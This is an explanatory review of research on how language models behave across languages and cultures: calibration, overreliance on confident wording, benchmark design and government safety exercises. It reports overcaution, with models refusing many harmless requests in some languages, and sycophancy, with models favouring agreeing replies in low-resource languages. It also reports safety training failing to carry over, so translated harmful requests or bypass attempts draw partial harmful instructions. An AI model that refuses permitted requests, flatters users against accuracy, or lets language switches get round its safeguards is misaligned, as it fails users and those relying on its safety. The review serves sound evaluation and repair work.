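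Confidence was useful for choosing which reading and topic questions to escalate. On knowledge and reasoning questions, it was almost no better than choosing at random, because the small models were often confident when wrong. Of the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, 63% to 86% were wrong, depending on the model. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

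### How readers respond to confident wording

Most users never see a probability, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and told it to express how certain it was. Native or advanced speakers then sorted its expressions of certainty into weak, moderate and strong. The share of strongly worded answers that were wrong was 11% in English, about 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

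Mandarin users would see many more confident mistakes than the difference between 11% and 18% suggests. GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers but only 42% of its English ones, so the share of all answers that were both strongly worded and wrong was:

- English: 0.42 × 11% = 5%
- Mandarin: 0.80 × 18% = 14%

Frequent strong wording is typical of Mandarin writing, according to earlier linguistic research. A model can therefore follow a language's normal style and still do little to help users spot its mistakes.

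The researchers measured reliance by showing bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the start of an answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
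| French | 55% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The risk is the estimated chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it anyway. It doesn't account for how often users see such answers, and GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak. But the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging protects Japanese readers less than its frequency suggests. This is probably because hedging is normal in Japanese speech and so doesn't clearly signal doubt. Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of this experiment because GPT-4o produced too few weak expressions in it.

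Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI system sounded, but not whether they would rely on it. Japanese readers rated strong wording as less confident than readers of the other six languages did. Italian and Hindi readers rated the weakest hedges as more confident than most others did. A language model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of these differences may come from the phrases themselves. Still, developers can't assume that a word-for-word translation of "probably" will convey the same probability.

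A model's final answer may also omit uncertainty that appeared in its reasoning. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that considered several meanings of a Swahili question in its written reasoning, then answered confidently without mentioning the uncertainty.

### Base models and random seeds

All 25 decision models that Du and colleagues tested scored between 87.1% and 91.4% in English. In Tamil, the eight built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 13.6 to 17.8 points lower, while the other 17 scored 2.9 to 5.7 points lower. Qwen3.8 already scored 21.4 points lower in Tamil than in English before any fine-tuning for decisions, compared with 3.9 points for Google's Gemma 4, so the weakness came from earlier training.

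When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8 on 24,000 English examples, it lost 19.6 points in Tamil. Replacing 8,000 of the examples with Tamil ones reduced the loss to 11.9 points. This suggests that a lack of Tamil data contributed to the loss, although fine-tuning did not fully make up for it.

They also repeated some of the fine-tuning with three random seeds. The average loss of accuracy outside English had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, so the seed can't explain the large differences in Tamil. Overconfidence relative to English varied by up to 0.9 points, which is large compared with its average of 1.6. The seed may therefore affect how well a model's confidence carries over to other languages, but three runs are too few to measure this precisely.

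The other studies mostly tested models as released, and Du and colleagues didn't repeat the pretraining. These studies' results can't show whether another copy of a model with the same English score would have been better calibrated in Tamil. They also don't show whether a deep ensemble, which gave some of the best results on shifted images, would help with unfamiliar languages.

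## Safety training in English and behaviour in other languages

A language model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers then teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it on example refusals and by preference training, in which judges favour responses that refuse such requests. Most of these examples and judgements are in English. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, cites earlier research in which such training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

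An English safety score comes from a held-out test in English, so it can't guarantee anything about requests in Yoruba. Translating a harmful request is a covariate shift, because the input changes but the right response is still to refuse. What counts as harmful can also differ between places, but most of the studies below avoid this problem by using translations of the same requests.

### Refusal rates by language

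Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that make up more than 1% of the archive, but only 43.9% in languages that make up less than 0.1%. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused, with the share of harmless requests refused in brackets.

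| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2.0%) | 92.7% (0.4%) |
| Japanese | 80.8% (0.8%) | 89.7% (2.4%) | 57.0% (0.6%) |
| Hindi | 66.3% (3.4%) | 92.7% (1.4%) | 67.0% (1.2%) |
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 86.2% (1.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) | 20.8% (9.8%) |

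The models' scores were within 9 points of each other in English but 63 points apart in Swahili. Llama did slightly better than Qwen in English and much worse in Japanese, which has plenty of training data. In Yoruba, Qwen refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones, so its refusals there offer little protection.

Faruna tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. With only 14 requests per language, each of the four lower rates has a standard error of about 13 points. The drop from English is too large to be sampling noise, but the order of the other four languages could easily be due to chance.

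Factors other than language may also have contributed to the drop. Faruna detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, which could miss a refusal written in Hausa. The English requests were also worded more directly than the others.

Counting harmful answers instead of refusals can make a model look safer than it is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion weights gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. The refusal rate stayed near 25%, while failed answers, such as misunderstandings and unusable text, rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Among larger models, refusal was the most common kind of harmless answer in every language.

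### Agreeing with the user

Safety training is also meant to limit sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in six models, 38 languages and 33 topics. The models didn't write answers. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then calculated which the model found more probable:

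- score of a reply = average log-probability of its tokens, given the prompt

The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply had the higher score. The five "unseen" languages, which include Khmer and Lao, are almost absent from fine-tuning data. The last two columns give the increase from high-resource to unseen languages, in percentage points.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Unseen | Increase, safety-critical topics | Increase, neutral topics |
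|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 28.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 40.9 | 34.6 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that models get no extra protection on safety-critical topics, such as illegal activities and drug use. When the language changes, agreement rises about as much on these topics as on neutral ones, so behaviour on them is no more robust. But models may still agree less often on safety-critical topics. For example, a model's agreement rate could rise from 10% to 30% on those topics and from 30% to 48% on neutral ones.

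Poor comprehension could explain part of the rise. A model that chose at random would have a sycophancy rate of 50%, so Qwen's increase from 26.3% to 45.2% may reflect only weaker comprehension. But random choice can't explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which their developers adapted to particular non-English languages, were about as sycophantic in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but much more sycophantic in unseen languages. This suggests that missing data is a cause. Shah and colleagues also attribute the problem to tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces, because they break words in unfamiliar scripts into many fragments. Languages whose words are fragmented this way usually have little training data too, so a correlation can't separate the two causes.

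### Is harm unrepresented, or represented without effect?

A model may answer a harmful Swahili request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. Two 2026 papers emphasize different explanations. Both rely on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes from its input. Researchers average a layer's activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. This gives a direction in activation space, and a request's position along it serves as a harm score.

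Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests and wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers calculated a harm direction for each language and measured how much of the English one it contained:

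- retained signal = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. At layer 16, the retained signal was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Literal and locally adapted requests gave nearly the same direction, so cultural wording was not the main reason for the signal loss.

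Aziz and colleagues used machine-translated requests and derived their direction from ten high-resource languages combined. For most languages, including low-resource ones, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one in the same language more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But harm scores were lower overall for low-resource languages, so fewer harmful requests reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

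These findings can both be true, because a small signal can still be a clear one. Suppose harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones in English but only 1 point above them in Swahili, a retained signal of 10%. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a harmful Swahili request outscores a harmless one depends on their spread:

- standard deviation of 0.3: 99%
- standard deviation of 2: 64%

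Oppong and colleagues themselves suggest that models "encode the concepts without routing them to safety mechanisms", which is close to the rival explanation.

The two papers still disagree about Amharic in Llama. Oppong and colleagues found a retained signal of −7%, meaning harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones on the English direction. Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in every language they tested, including Amharic in Llama 3.1. The papers used different requests, reference directions and layers (16 and 10 for Llama), any of which might explain the difference.

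Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational and warn that tokenizers fragment Amharic so badly that they may distort the measurements. Aziz and colleagues took harmful requests from safety tests and harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so their score may partly reflect topic or phrasing.

Other research partly supports the view that models represent harm but don't act on it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm directions for English and Indian languages were closely aligned (0.90 on a scale where 1 is identical) in the middle layers of one multilingual model. The change that produced a refusal came in later layers and was almost unrelated to that direction. But evidence from better-resourced languages may not apply to Twi. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier claim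 that refusal works the same way in all languages, because that claim was based on 14 languages and only one of them, Yoruba, was truly low-resource.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to apply both measures to the same models, layers and requests, using harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. If even a direction learned from Amharic examples could not separate harmful from harmless requests, the model would lack a usable representation of harm in Amharic. If the English direction separated them well, and raising the harm scores to English levels restored refusals of harmful requests only, the model would represent harm in Amharic but fail to use that representation to refuse.

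Aziz and colleagues have partly run this second test, and the explanation for the failures seems to depend on the model. They trained a small classifier on the activations and strengthened the harm signal whenever the classifier judged a request harmful. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered. It had correctly identified 68% of those that Qwen still answered, but the stronger signal didn't make Qwen refuse them.

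### Learning from the model's own English answers

If a model already refuses in English, it may be able to teach itself to refuse in other languages. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request in English and in the other language, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the other language. The student sees only the other language. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's, with more weight on some words than others:

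- weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word)

Training therefore concentrates on points where the teacher model has high confidence and the student model's predictions differ, such as the start of a refusal. Nobody has to write example answers in any language. The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table gives failure rates on 315 harmful requests before and after training, counting both unsafe and unusable answers as failures.

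| Language | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% → 0.6% | 13.7% → 1.0% |
| Bengali | 14.0% → 2.2% | 22.2% → 3.8% |
| Korean | 17.5% → 1.3% | 13.3% → 2.2% |
| Javanese | 39.4% → 5.1% | 19.7% → 16.8% |
| Swahili | 69.5% → 4.1% | 94.9% → 67.6% |

Llama's safety failures in Swahili almost disappeared after further training that included no Swahili requests, while its English safety improved and its score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%. So refusing in English did not structurally conflict with refusing in Swahili. Llama already had most of what it needed to refuse in Swahili, but its original safety training had not applied it to that language. This looks like underspecification, since a model that refuses only in English and one that refuses in every language can have the same English score. Repeating the original safety training with different seeds would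 show whether chance affects which kind of model a developer gets.

Qwen's remaining failures in Swahili have a different cause, since unusable answers made up 61.0 of the 67.6 points and unsafe ones only 6.7. In one example, the model identified the harm in its English reasoning, but its Swahili reply made no sense. Better safety training can't fix such replies if the model can't write Swahili. The failure rate in Javanese barely fell on this test, but it fell from 18.0% to 3.2% on a second set of 500 requests.

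A repair can also target a small part of the network. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for connections that support refusal in both English and another language, then trained less than 1% of the model's weights. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of harmful answers fell from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili. This fits the idea that languages share a refusal mechanism that some requests fail to activate.

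### Harmless requests refused by mistake

A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, so a repair has to be tested on harmless requests too. Aziz and colleagues report results for both harmful and harmless requests. Their method also removes the harm signal when the classifier labels a request harmless. They adjusted the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language.

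| Model and language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2% → 96.7% | 1.0% → 3.6% |
| Gemma, Yoruba | 66.6% → 90.4% | 30.4% → 25.6% |
| Qwen, Sinhala | 41.4% → 74.7% | 11.6% → 25.6% |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% → 32.2% | 5.4% → 10.4% |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 43.5% → 87.2% | 39.8% → 48.6% |
| Llama, Yoruba | 20.8% → 32.7% | 9.8% → 9.2% |

Across the six low-resource languages, the three models refused 67.2% of harmful requests, up from 43.9%, and 12.7% of harmless ones, up from 9.9%. Without the local examples, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma, but Llama refused fewer harmful requests than before in all six languages. With AdaSteer, a competing method given the same examples, the models refused 52.8% of harmless requests.

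Even a modest rise in mistaken refusals can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests in Sinhala are harmful. With Qwen's figures, the repair would change the number of refusals by:

- harmful requests: 10 × (74.7% − 41.4%) = 3 more
- harmless requests: 990 × (25.6% − 11.6%) = 139 more

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the three harmful answers could do.

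The harmless requests in this test were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell from harmful ones. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, found that models often refused close to half of its harmless requests, in English as well as in six African languages. It suggests that models react to alarming words rather than the meaning of the whole sentence. The models also gave more off-target answers in the African languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures mistaken refusals with harmless requests that closely match harmful ones, and includes 16 languages left out of the safety training. A developer who tests a repair only on ordinary instructions will probably underestimate how often the repaired model refuses legitimate questions about medicines, crime or self-defence.

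## Why cultural shift is seldom tested, and what a test needs

Standard robustness tests rarely involve culture. Richards and colleagues list six that researchers commonly run on ImageNet classifiers, none of which compares countries. One repeats the original collection method, two contain drawings and other artwork, one shows objects in unusual positions and settings, one contains artificially damaged photographs, and one contains pictures that fooled an earlier model.

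Safety research on language models has a similar gap. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the lead of English-only papers had grown from 5 to 83.

Yet culture is a busy field of research. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park et al., 2024) covers more than 300 papers. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) counts 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with benchmarks in languages other than English. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin et al., 2025) finds 105 text datasets for evaluating cultural awareness, 74 of them from 2024 or later.

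### What the cultural benchmarks measure

Many of the 2,024 multilingual benchmarks have little to do with culture. The most common task is sorting texts into categories, and the most common source is news. A set of Hindi news articles sorted by topic would count as a multilingual benchmark, although it reveals almost nothing about Indian norms. Health and law, where local rules matter more, account for only 4.5% and 3.8% of the benchmarks. English was the most frequent language even after Wu, Wang and colleagues excluded English-only benchmarks.

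The 105 cultural datasets are more relevant, but 102 of them compare a model only with a group's majority or typical view. They also leave some kinds of bias untested. In an exercise that Singapore's media regulator and Humane Intelligence reported in 2025, 362 experts examined four language models in nine Asian countries and recorded 3,222 instances of cultural bias. Wu, Chin and colleagues checked whether existing benchmarks could have caught the problems found in Singapore. Only six benchmarks covered the country, and none of the six examined gender, ethnicity or socio-economic status, where the experts had found significant biases.

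It is unclear how many studies combine a cultural test with repeated training runs, calibration or a culture left out of the training data. The two benchmark surveys classified datasets by features such as language, topic and scoring method, not by whether anyone had retrained a model. The number of such studies is probably small, because most benchmarks test finished models, and developers usually release the result of only one training run for each.

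Du and colleagues came close to testing cultural shift with their decision models. They measured accuracy and confidence in 14 languages and repeated some of the fine-tuning with three seeds, but their questions had the same answers in every language. The CC-MEDIATION experiment removed whole countries from the training data but did not control for the smaller amount of data. The causes of the well-documented cultural differences in scores are therefore understudied.

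### Why blur is easier to test than culture

Programs are much worse at adapting a test to another culture than at blurring its photographs. A program can blur 50,000 photographs in minutes, and every label stays correct. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark for models that handle text and images, reports that automatic methods could adapt only a small fraction of an existing safety benchmark to Korea. Language models can write new test questions, but Wu, Chin and colleagues warn that they do this poorly for the cultures they have the least information about, which most need testing.

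The alternative is to pay local people. Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the multilingual benchmarks of 2021 to 2024 cost more than $11 million, assuming ten cents per example. Ten cents might pay for labeling an existing text, but it would hardly cover writing a new question and having several people check it. At $5 per question, a test with 1,000 questions for each of 20 groups would cost $100,000. That is a lot for a university team but little for a large AI company, so cost can't fully explain why such tests are rare.

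Suitable annotators can also be hard to find. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study which found that 75% of annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a popular website for hiring them, were in the United States and 16% were in India. Recruiting annotators in other countries often requires a local partner.

Disputed labels are another obstacle. A drop in accuracy on questions about manners may mean that the model is wrong or that the annotators disagree about the answer, whereas a drop on blurred photographs means that the model has become worse at recognising them. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, points out that a single "safe" or "unsafe" label hides such disagreement. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) say in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence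 of AI* that the field lacks a working definition of culture and has mostly tested it piecemeal.

Developers also have an incentive to improve the scores that customers and competitors already follow. For example, a team that reports only ImageNet results would keep the English-caption filter that Pouget and colleagues tested, and might never learn that the filter made the model worse at recognising landmarks.

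### Cultural content in training data

Training data may also become less cultural as model development proceeds. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from public datasets, most of them used to train language models. An example counted as cultural if it involved topics such as local food, holidays, social norms or stereotypes.

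| Stage | Dataset | Cultural examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Training in reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Part of the decline in cultural content comes from a change in the mix of subjects. Mathematics makes up less than 0.1% of the pretraining sample, 42% of the fine-tuning data and 89% of the reasoning data. But cultural content also declines within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, it falls from 88% in pretraining to 49% in fine-tuning.

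The published figures make it possible to separate the two effects. If each subject in the fine-tuning data had kept its pretraining share of cultural content, 35% of the examples would have been cultural:

- change of subject: 65% − 35% = 30 points
- less cultural content within subjects: 35% − 12% = 23 points

The true decline may be smaller than the measured one. The researchers labelled whole documents in the pretraining data but only the users' prompts in the later datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. They also took up to 10,000 documents from each language other than English, which gives small languages more weight than they have in the full collection.

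The labels are uncertain. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the model's cultural labels scored between 0.11 and 0.61 against the human majority, depending on the language, and people scored between 0.24 and 0.57 against one another. Labels this noisy can support the contrast between 65% and 0.8%, but not a claim about the order of fine-tuning and preference training.

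More languages don't necessarily bring more cultural content. As Sahu and colleagues added languages to their count, the number of places mentioned kept rising, but the overall share of cultural content levelled off. How the data was collected mattered more. In the Aya dataset, written by volunteers around the world, 68% of the prompts were cultural. Cohere, the company behind the study, says in its summary of *The Culture Funnel* (2026) that such community-sourced data is expensive to collect at scale.

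The study suggests how underspecification could arise during later training, though it doesn't show that models forget cultural knowledge at that stage. If the later data contain few cultural examples, a model that handles such cases badly can fit the data about as well as one that handles them well, and mathematics and coding tests won't reveal the difference.

Sahu and colleagues also tried to make better use of the cultural examples that remain. They fine-tuned a small model on 3.1 million examples labelled by culture, place and subject. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised accuracy by 8 points on a test of social etiquette and 6 points on a test of stereotypes, but lowered it by 1 point on everyday cultural knowledge. In a separate experiment, further training an already fine-tuned model on the cultural examples alone hardly changed its cultural scores and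 lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. The gains from labelling are promising but need confirming in repeated runs, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw scores range over 7.7 points when only the random seed changed.

### How many questions?

Suppose a company's model scores 80% on the usual test, and the company wants to know whether it works equally well for ten groups of users. People from each group should write the questions, because translated questions would miss subjects that matter only locally. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that a local Chinese exam matched human judgements of models better than translated exams did, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.47 and 0.49, though that result covers only one language.

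The number of questions depends on the smallest fall the company wants to detect. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the usual formula is:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 questions per group

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it exists. Smaller differences need many more questions:

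| Fall from 80% | Questions per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 |
| 5 points | 1,090 |
| 2 points | 6,500 |

A test needs fewer questions when each one can be used in two languages, such as English and Tamil, because a question that is hard in one is often hard in the other. If 15% of the answers change between right and wrong from one language to the other, about 460 pairs of questions are enough to detect a five-point fall in accuracy. Locally written questions usually have no counterpart in the other language, so a test that uses them needs the full 1,090.

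The company should report each group's score separately and show the lowest. But the lowest score can mislead, because one group will come last even if the model performs equally well for all of them. With 100 questions per group and a true accuracy of 80% everywhere, the lowest of ten scores would typically be about 74%. With 1,090 questions, it would be about 78%. A company that compares all ten groups with its usual test can keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5% by using about 1,850 questions per group, or it can retest the worst group on new questions.

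### Finding the cause of a failure

A large set of local questions can show that a model fails, but not why. To look for underspecification, the developer has to train several copies that tie on the usual test and compare their local scores. Suppose the copies' true local accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the choice of 1,090 questions adds an error of 1.2 points. The uncertainty about the training method's average accuracy is then roughly:

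- one copy: √(2² + 1.2²) = 2.3 points
- five copies: √(2²/5 + 1.2²) = 1.5 points

With a single copy, adding more questions could never bring this below 2 points. Measuring the spread between copies takes more runs. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three copies, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

Most developers can't afford to pretrain a large model ten times, but they can repeat the fine-tuning and pretrain smaller versions from scratch. Repeating only the fine-tuning will probably understate how much the models' behavior varies, since D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of BERT from the same pretraining run behaved alike.

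To test the effect of missing local data, the developer can train one version of the model without one country's examples and another without the same number of randomly chosen examples. If the first version does worse in that country, the cause is the loss of local examples and not just the smaller dataset.

The test should also include some questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as the boiling point of water, to separate language problems from missing local knowledge. Dev and colleagues call these questions "culturally agnostic".

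The test should also record the model's confidence for each group. With about 1,000 answers in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would show a calibration error of around 3 points by chance, so only larger gaps between groups are informative. The company should also report, for each group, what share of answers passes its confidence threshold and how many of those are right.

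Finally, people from several groups should label some of the same questions, and the test should keep every label. Suppose seven of ten local annotators consider a gift offensive. Scoring against the majority label would reward a model for calling it offensive with complete confidence. Comparing the model's probabilities with the 70/30 split would instead reward it for reflecting the disagreement. Annotators should also explain their choices and read one another's explanations before voting again, to help separate misunderstandings from real differences in standards.

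### MLCommons' tests in Asia

MLCommons is building a cultural test with partners in Asia. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Local teams thought of the situations, wrote most of the prompts in English and translated them by hand. Each prompt combines a short question with a picture. In one, the user asks "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending someone's funeral, so a helpful answer should mention the taboo.

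The benchmark gives separate scores for safety and cultural appropriateness. Encouraging someone to give a clock as a gift is safe but may be inappropriate, while encouraging them to bring an e-cigarette into Singapore is unsafe because doing so is illegal. According to MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*, partners are also adapting the definitions of harm to each region.

Three annotators judged each answer in a sample. Their agreement was 0.91 or higher in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Procedures for settling the labels also differed by place, so the gap may not reflect how much people in each country disagree. The annotator groups were narrow too. Singapore's annotators for local languages worked in Malay and Tamil, which left out the country's Chinese majority.

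Parrish and colleagues tested three models whose names they withheld. A separate automated check looked for answers that were badly ungrammatical or contained factual errors, such as misidentifying the picture:

| Place | Ungrammatical, English | Ungrammatical, local languages | Inaccurate, English | Inaccurate, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 43.9% |
| Pakistan | 0% | 28.6% | 20.5% | 40.3% |
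| Bangladesh | 0% | 21.7% | 22.5% | 36.1% |
| Singapore | 0.7% | 20.4% | 21.4% | 36.9% |
| Korea | 1.7% | 18.2% | 35.4% | 43.2% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 0.6% | 26.8% | 26.3% |

The models' weak language skills explain some of their failures in languages other than English, except in Taiwan. But at least a fifth of the English answers were also inaccurate, which suggests that the models did not know the local objects and customs or failed to recognise them in pictures.

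The safety and appropriateness scores are much less certain. For models with few violations, the automated judge missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people found. If a judge misses two-thirds of violations and raises no false alarms, a true rate of 12% will look like 4%. The scores are also based on only one answer per prompt from each model. In a pilot that collected three, all three received the same safety judgement for 80% to 97% of prompts, depending on the country and language.

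The planned test sets have 57 to 300 prompts per language. By the sample-size formula, the smallest sets can reliably detect only drops of about 24 points or more from a score of 80%, and the largest only drops of about 10 points or more. Parrish and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend using the automated judge only to assist human review.

### Government safety institutes

Government institutes have focused on whether safety training carries over between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and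 attempts to bypass safeguards.

Both models usually did slightly worse outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. Protection against attempts to bypass safeguards was weakest. In five languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions, which a simple count of refusals could miss.

A full set had 699 prompts, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a gap of 10 points between languages is unlikely to be chance. Individual categories had as few as 100 prompts and a standard error of about 4 points, so smaller gaps there could easily be chance. Most languages also had only one run and few annotators. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is inadequate and that prompts should fit the local context. For example, a translated prompt that keeps English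 names can mix two languages.

Local participation doesn't guarantee local control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but did not choose the models or define the measures. Most of the prompts came from existing American and Japanese datasets, so the exercise tested how well shared safety rules work in Kiswahili, not whether Kenyans would have chosen the same rules.

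*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the institutes' next joint exercise, in which they moved on to testing AI agents that carry out tasks. They again started from English material, which they translated into eight other languages. This time they used two automated judges instead of one, and translated the instructions to the models and judges to see whether this changed the results.
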